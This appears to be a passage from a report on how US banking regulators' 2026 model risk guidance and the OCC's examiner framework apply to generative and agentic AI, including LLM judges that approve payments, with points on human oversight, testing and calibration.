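The main US guidance on model risk changed in April 2026, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new text jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the documents it replaced include the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, which research papers still often cite, and a 2021 statement about models that support controls against money laundering.

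The new guidance covers validation, monitoring, governance and products from outside suppliers. Validation includes checking whether a model's design is sound and comparing its results with actual outcomes. But the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance doesn't cover software that follows fixed rules, or generative or agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also sets no enforceable standards.

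The guidance therefore covers a statistical fraud detector but not an LLM that judges payments. A bank that replaces the detector with an LLM is then using a system outside the guidance, even if both make the same decision. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on how banks use generative and agentic AI.

The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for its examiners. In it, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence" and covers uses such as payments and fraud detection. A footnote says that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the new framework is more relevant to generative or agentic models (OCC, 2026). In late 2026, an LLM judge at a national bank therefore falls mainly under the November framework.

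The framework bases risk on what a system's actions could lead to and how much humans oversee it, not on how technically sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple agent allowed to start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, a small judge that can release a large payment should get more scrutiny than a powerful one that only comments on an agent's work.

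Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes what examiners may consider. Several points bear directly on a judge:

- The bank can define what the system may do and when a person must review or suspend it.
- Testing can become more rigorous and more independent as the possible harm increases.
- Monitoring can cover rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance.
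- A person who oversees the system needs both the authority and a practical way to intervene.

These are suggestions, and the framework creates no new requirements for banks. It doesn't reduce their existing legal duties either, so a bank can't avoid a duty by letting a model make the decision.

State regulators also supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state agencies' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers in September that examiners may use.

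*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) recommends treating judges' scores as evidence for diagnosing problems, not as the truth. For high-risk financial uses, it recommends that banks calibrate a judge against cases rated by people and have experts recheck it periodically. At the ordering company, such a check would have exposed the misfiled notes, but someone would still have had to connect them to the gate.
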